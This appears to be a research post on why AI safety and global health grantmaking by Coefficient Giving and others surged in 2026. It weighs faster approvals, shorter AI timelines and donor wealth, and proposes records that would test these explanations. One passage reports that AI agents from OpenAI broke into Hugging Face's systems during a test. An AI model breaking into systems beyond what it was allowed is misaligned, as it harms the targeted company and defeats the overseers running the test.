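In March 2026 Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. By September, Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to technical safety, security and field-building, nearly three times its 2025 total. It committed $352 million in August, $1 million more than in all of 2025.

Very large grants contributed a lot. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is establishing. Its staff also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. If all four fall under the headings in the $1 billion forecast, they make up almost a third of it. The field's income will rise more gradually than the commitments, because some of this money is for later years.

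Coefficient Giving cites two main reasons for the urgency. The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking now expects transformative AI sooner, because of better models, AI agents that write software, AI companies' fast-growing revenue and personal experience with the tools. This supports the release explanation, though the change in expectations came from many developments rather than one model. The organisation also expects a wave of new donors, and wants grantees to hire and plan now so that they can use that money well.

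Faster approvals help explain how the funder could act on these reasons so quickly. A typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator, and staff led a project in spring 2026 to speed up the process. They approved the grant for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. They also encouraged strong grantees to ask for more money, including for computing and salaries. A $70 million renewal for a familiar organisation needn't take ten times as much work as a $7 million one, so larger requests raised the amount each grantmaker could commit.

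The timing fits this account well. Berger had based his warning on a shortage of grantmaker time, the process changed in the spring, and commitments had surged by August. Money was already plentiful when he wrote, since nearly every Coefficient Giving fund had a higher budget for the year. Staff time was still the main limit in September, but staff were now committing much more money per hour of work.

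A rival explanation for August is that donors were alarmed by the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI agents from OpenAI broke into the company's systems during a test, and Redwood helped investigate. But Coefficient Giving mentions the attack in its post only when describing Redwood's work and does not list it among the reasons for giving more. Redwood's $36 million grant also came eight months before the attack.

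Most of the August grants probably began earlier too. At the usual pace, a project that started just after the attack would have received conditional approval in late August at the earliest. The 12-day approval shows that some grants could have moved faster, and the attack may have helped pending applications, but it is unlikely to have produced most of the $352 million.

Coefficient Giving's grants to other causes are stronger evidence against the attack as the main explanation, because an attack by AI agents would not explain an increase in global health giving. The funder's largest-ever grant to the Against Malaria Foundation also came in August, according to the charity's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). In July, Coefficient Giving had raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion. It had planned about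 $100 million a year for 2023 to 2025, so this part of its global health giving grew about tenfold while its AI commitments roughly tripled.

The global health increase strengthens the wealth explanation for 2026. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, attributes the faster spending to an expected rise in philanthropic funding from Good Ventures and other donors. Coefficient Giving could justify spending more before the money arrived because it expected to have more later. The timing of the budget decisions may also have contributed. The three-year plan for GiveWell ended in 2025, and Open Philanthropy had said in its March 2024 review that it would revisit the split between its portfolios before the end of 2026.

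The expected AI commitments, the $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations and more than $150 million for biosecurity add up to over $2.15 billion, which is more than the $2 billion total that Smith reported Coefficient Giving was on track to give. The $2 billion figure may cover payments rather than commitments, or it may have been out of date.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) also gave more, going from $35 million in 2025 to about $64 million in 2026. Before its 2026 rounds, SFF estimated that it would distribute $20 million to $40 million in total and named Tallinn as the funder. Moskovitz then joined the main round and supplied nearly half of its $63.13 million. His contribution accounts for almost all of the increase from 2025.

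Moskovitz's decision may also reflect Coefficient Giving's limited staff. Besides SFF, he agreed to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new grant process that Oliver Habryka announced in July 2026. Both use outside evaluators, so Moskovitz could fund more projects without adding to the work of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers. He may equally have wanted a second opinion on what to fund.

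The Hugging Face attack came too late to influence who applied to the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), because applications closed on 22 April. It could still have affected the amounts, which SFF announced on 30 September. *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* estimated that the general Main Track would distribute $10 million to $20 million, and the track distributed $13.49 million. Most of the excess over SFF's estimates came from the Freedom Track, which recommended $31.22 million against an estimate of $2 million to $4 million. A general increase in alarm should have raised Main Track funding as well, so the Freedom Track evaluators' judgements, or the weight the Funders gave them, probably mattered more.

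### Records that would settle more

The date of the first conversation about each grant would be more useful than the date of payment. If releases prompt grantmakers to look for projects, first conversations should cluster in the weeks after a surprising model is released, even when investigations of different lengths spread the payments over the following year. Coefficient Giving publishes the median time that different kinds of grantee wait for payment, so it must already record some of the later steps. Approval dates by month would also allow the comparison between AI and biosecurity in 2023.

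Rejected applications would show whether the funders or the applicants had changed. Similar proposals should succeed more often after a release if it made funders more willing to give, while the number of good proposals should rise if it brought in better applicants, even if the funders' standards stayed the same. Some small programmes already publish part of this record. According to Manifund, grantmaking.ai received 581 applications in its 2026 round, screened out 143 and funded 33. Its reviewers endorsed 91, so at least 58 endorsed projects received nothing. The same figures from Coefficient Giving for 2023 to 2026 would help show whether it ran short of good projects or of people to assess them.

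Yearly figures for donors' assets would allow a proper test of the wealth explanation, especially if they separated cash and public shares from stakes in private AI companies. After the losses of 2022, Open Philanthropy gave its assets as a percentage of their 2021 level, which let readers compare them with its budgets but didn't reveal the couple's exact wealth. A similar figure for each later year would show whether the spending increases of 2025 and 2026 came before or after a gain in assets.

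Budget records with the date of each revision would narrow the possibilities most. If Moskovitz and Tuna had approved the larger AI budget for 2025 by the end of 2024, DeepSeek R1, o3 and GPT-5 could not have prompted it, although earlier models still could have. For 2026, the records would show how much of August's $352 million they had agreed to spend before the attack on Hugging Face.
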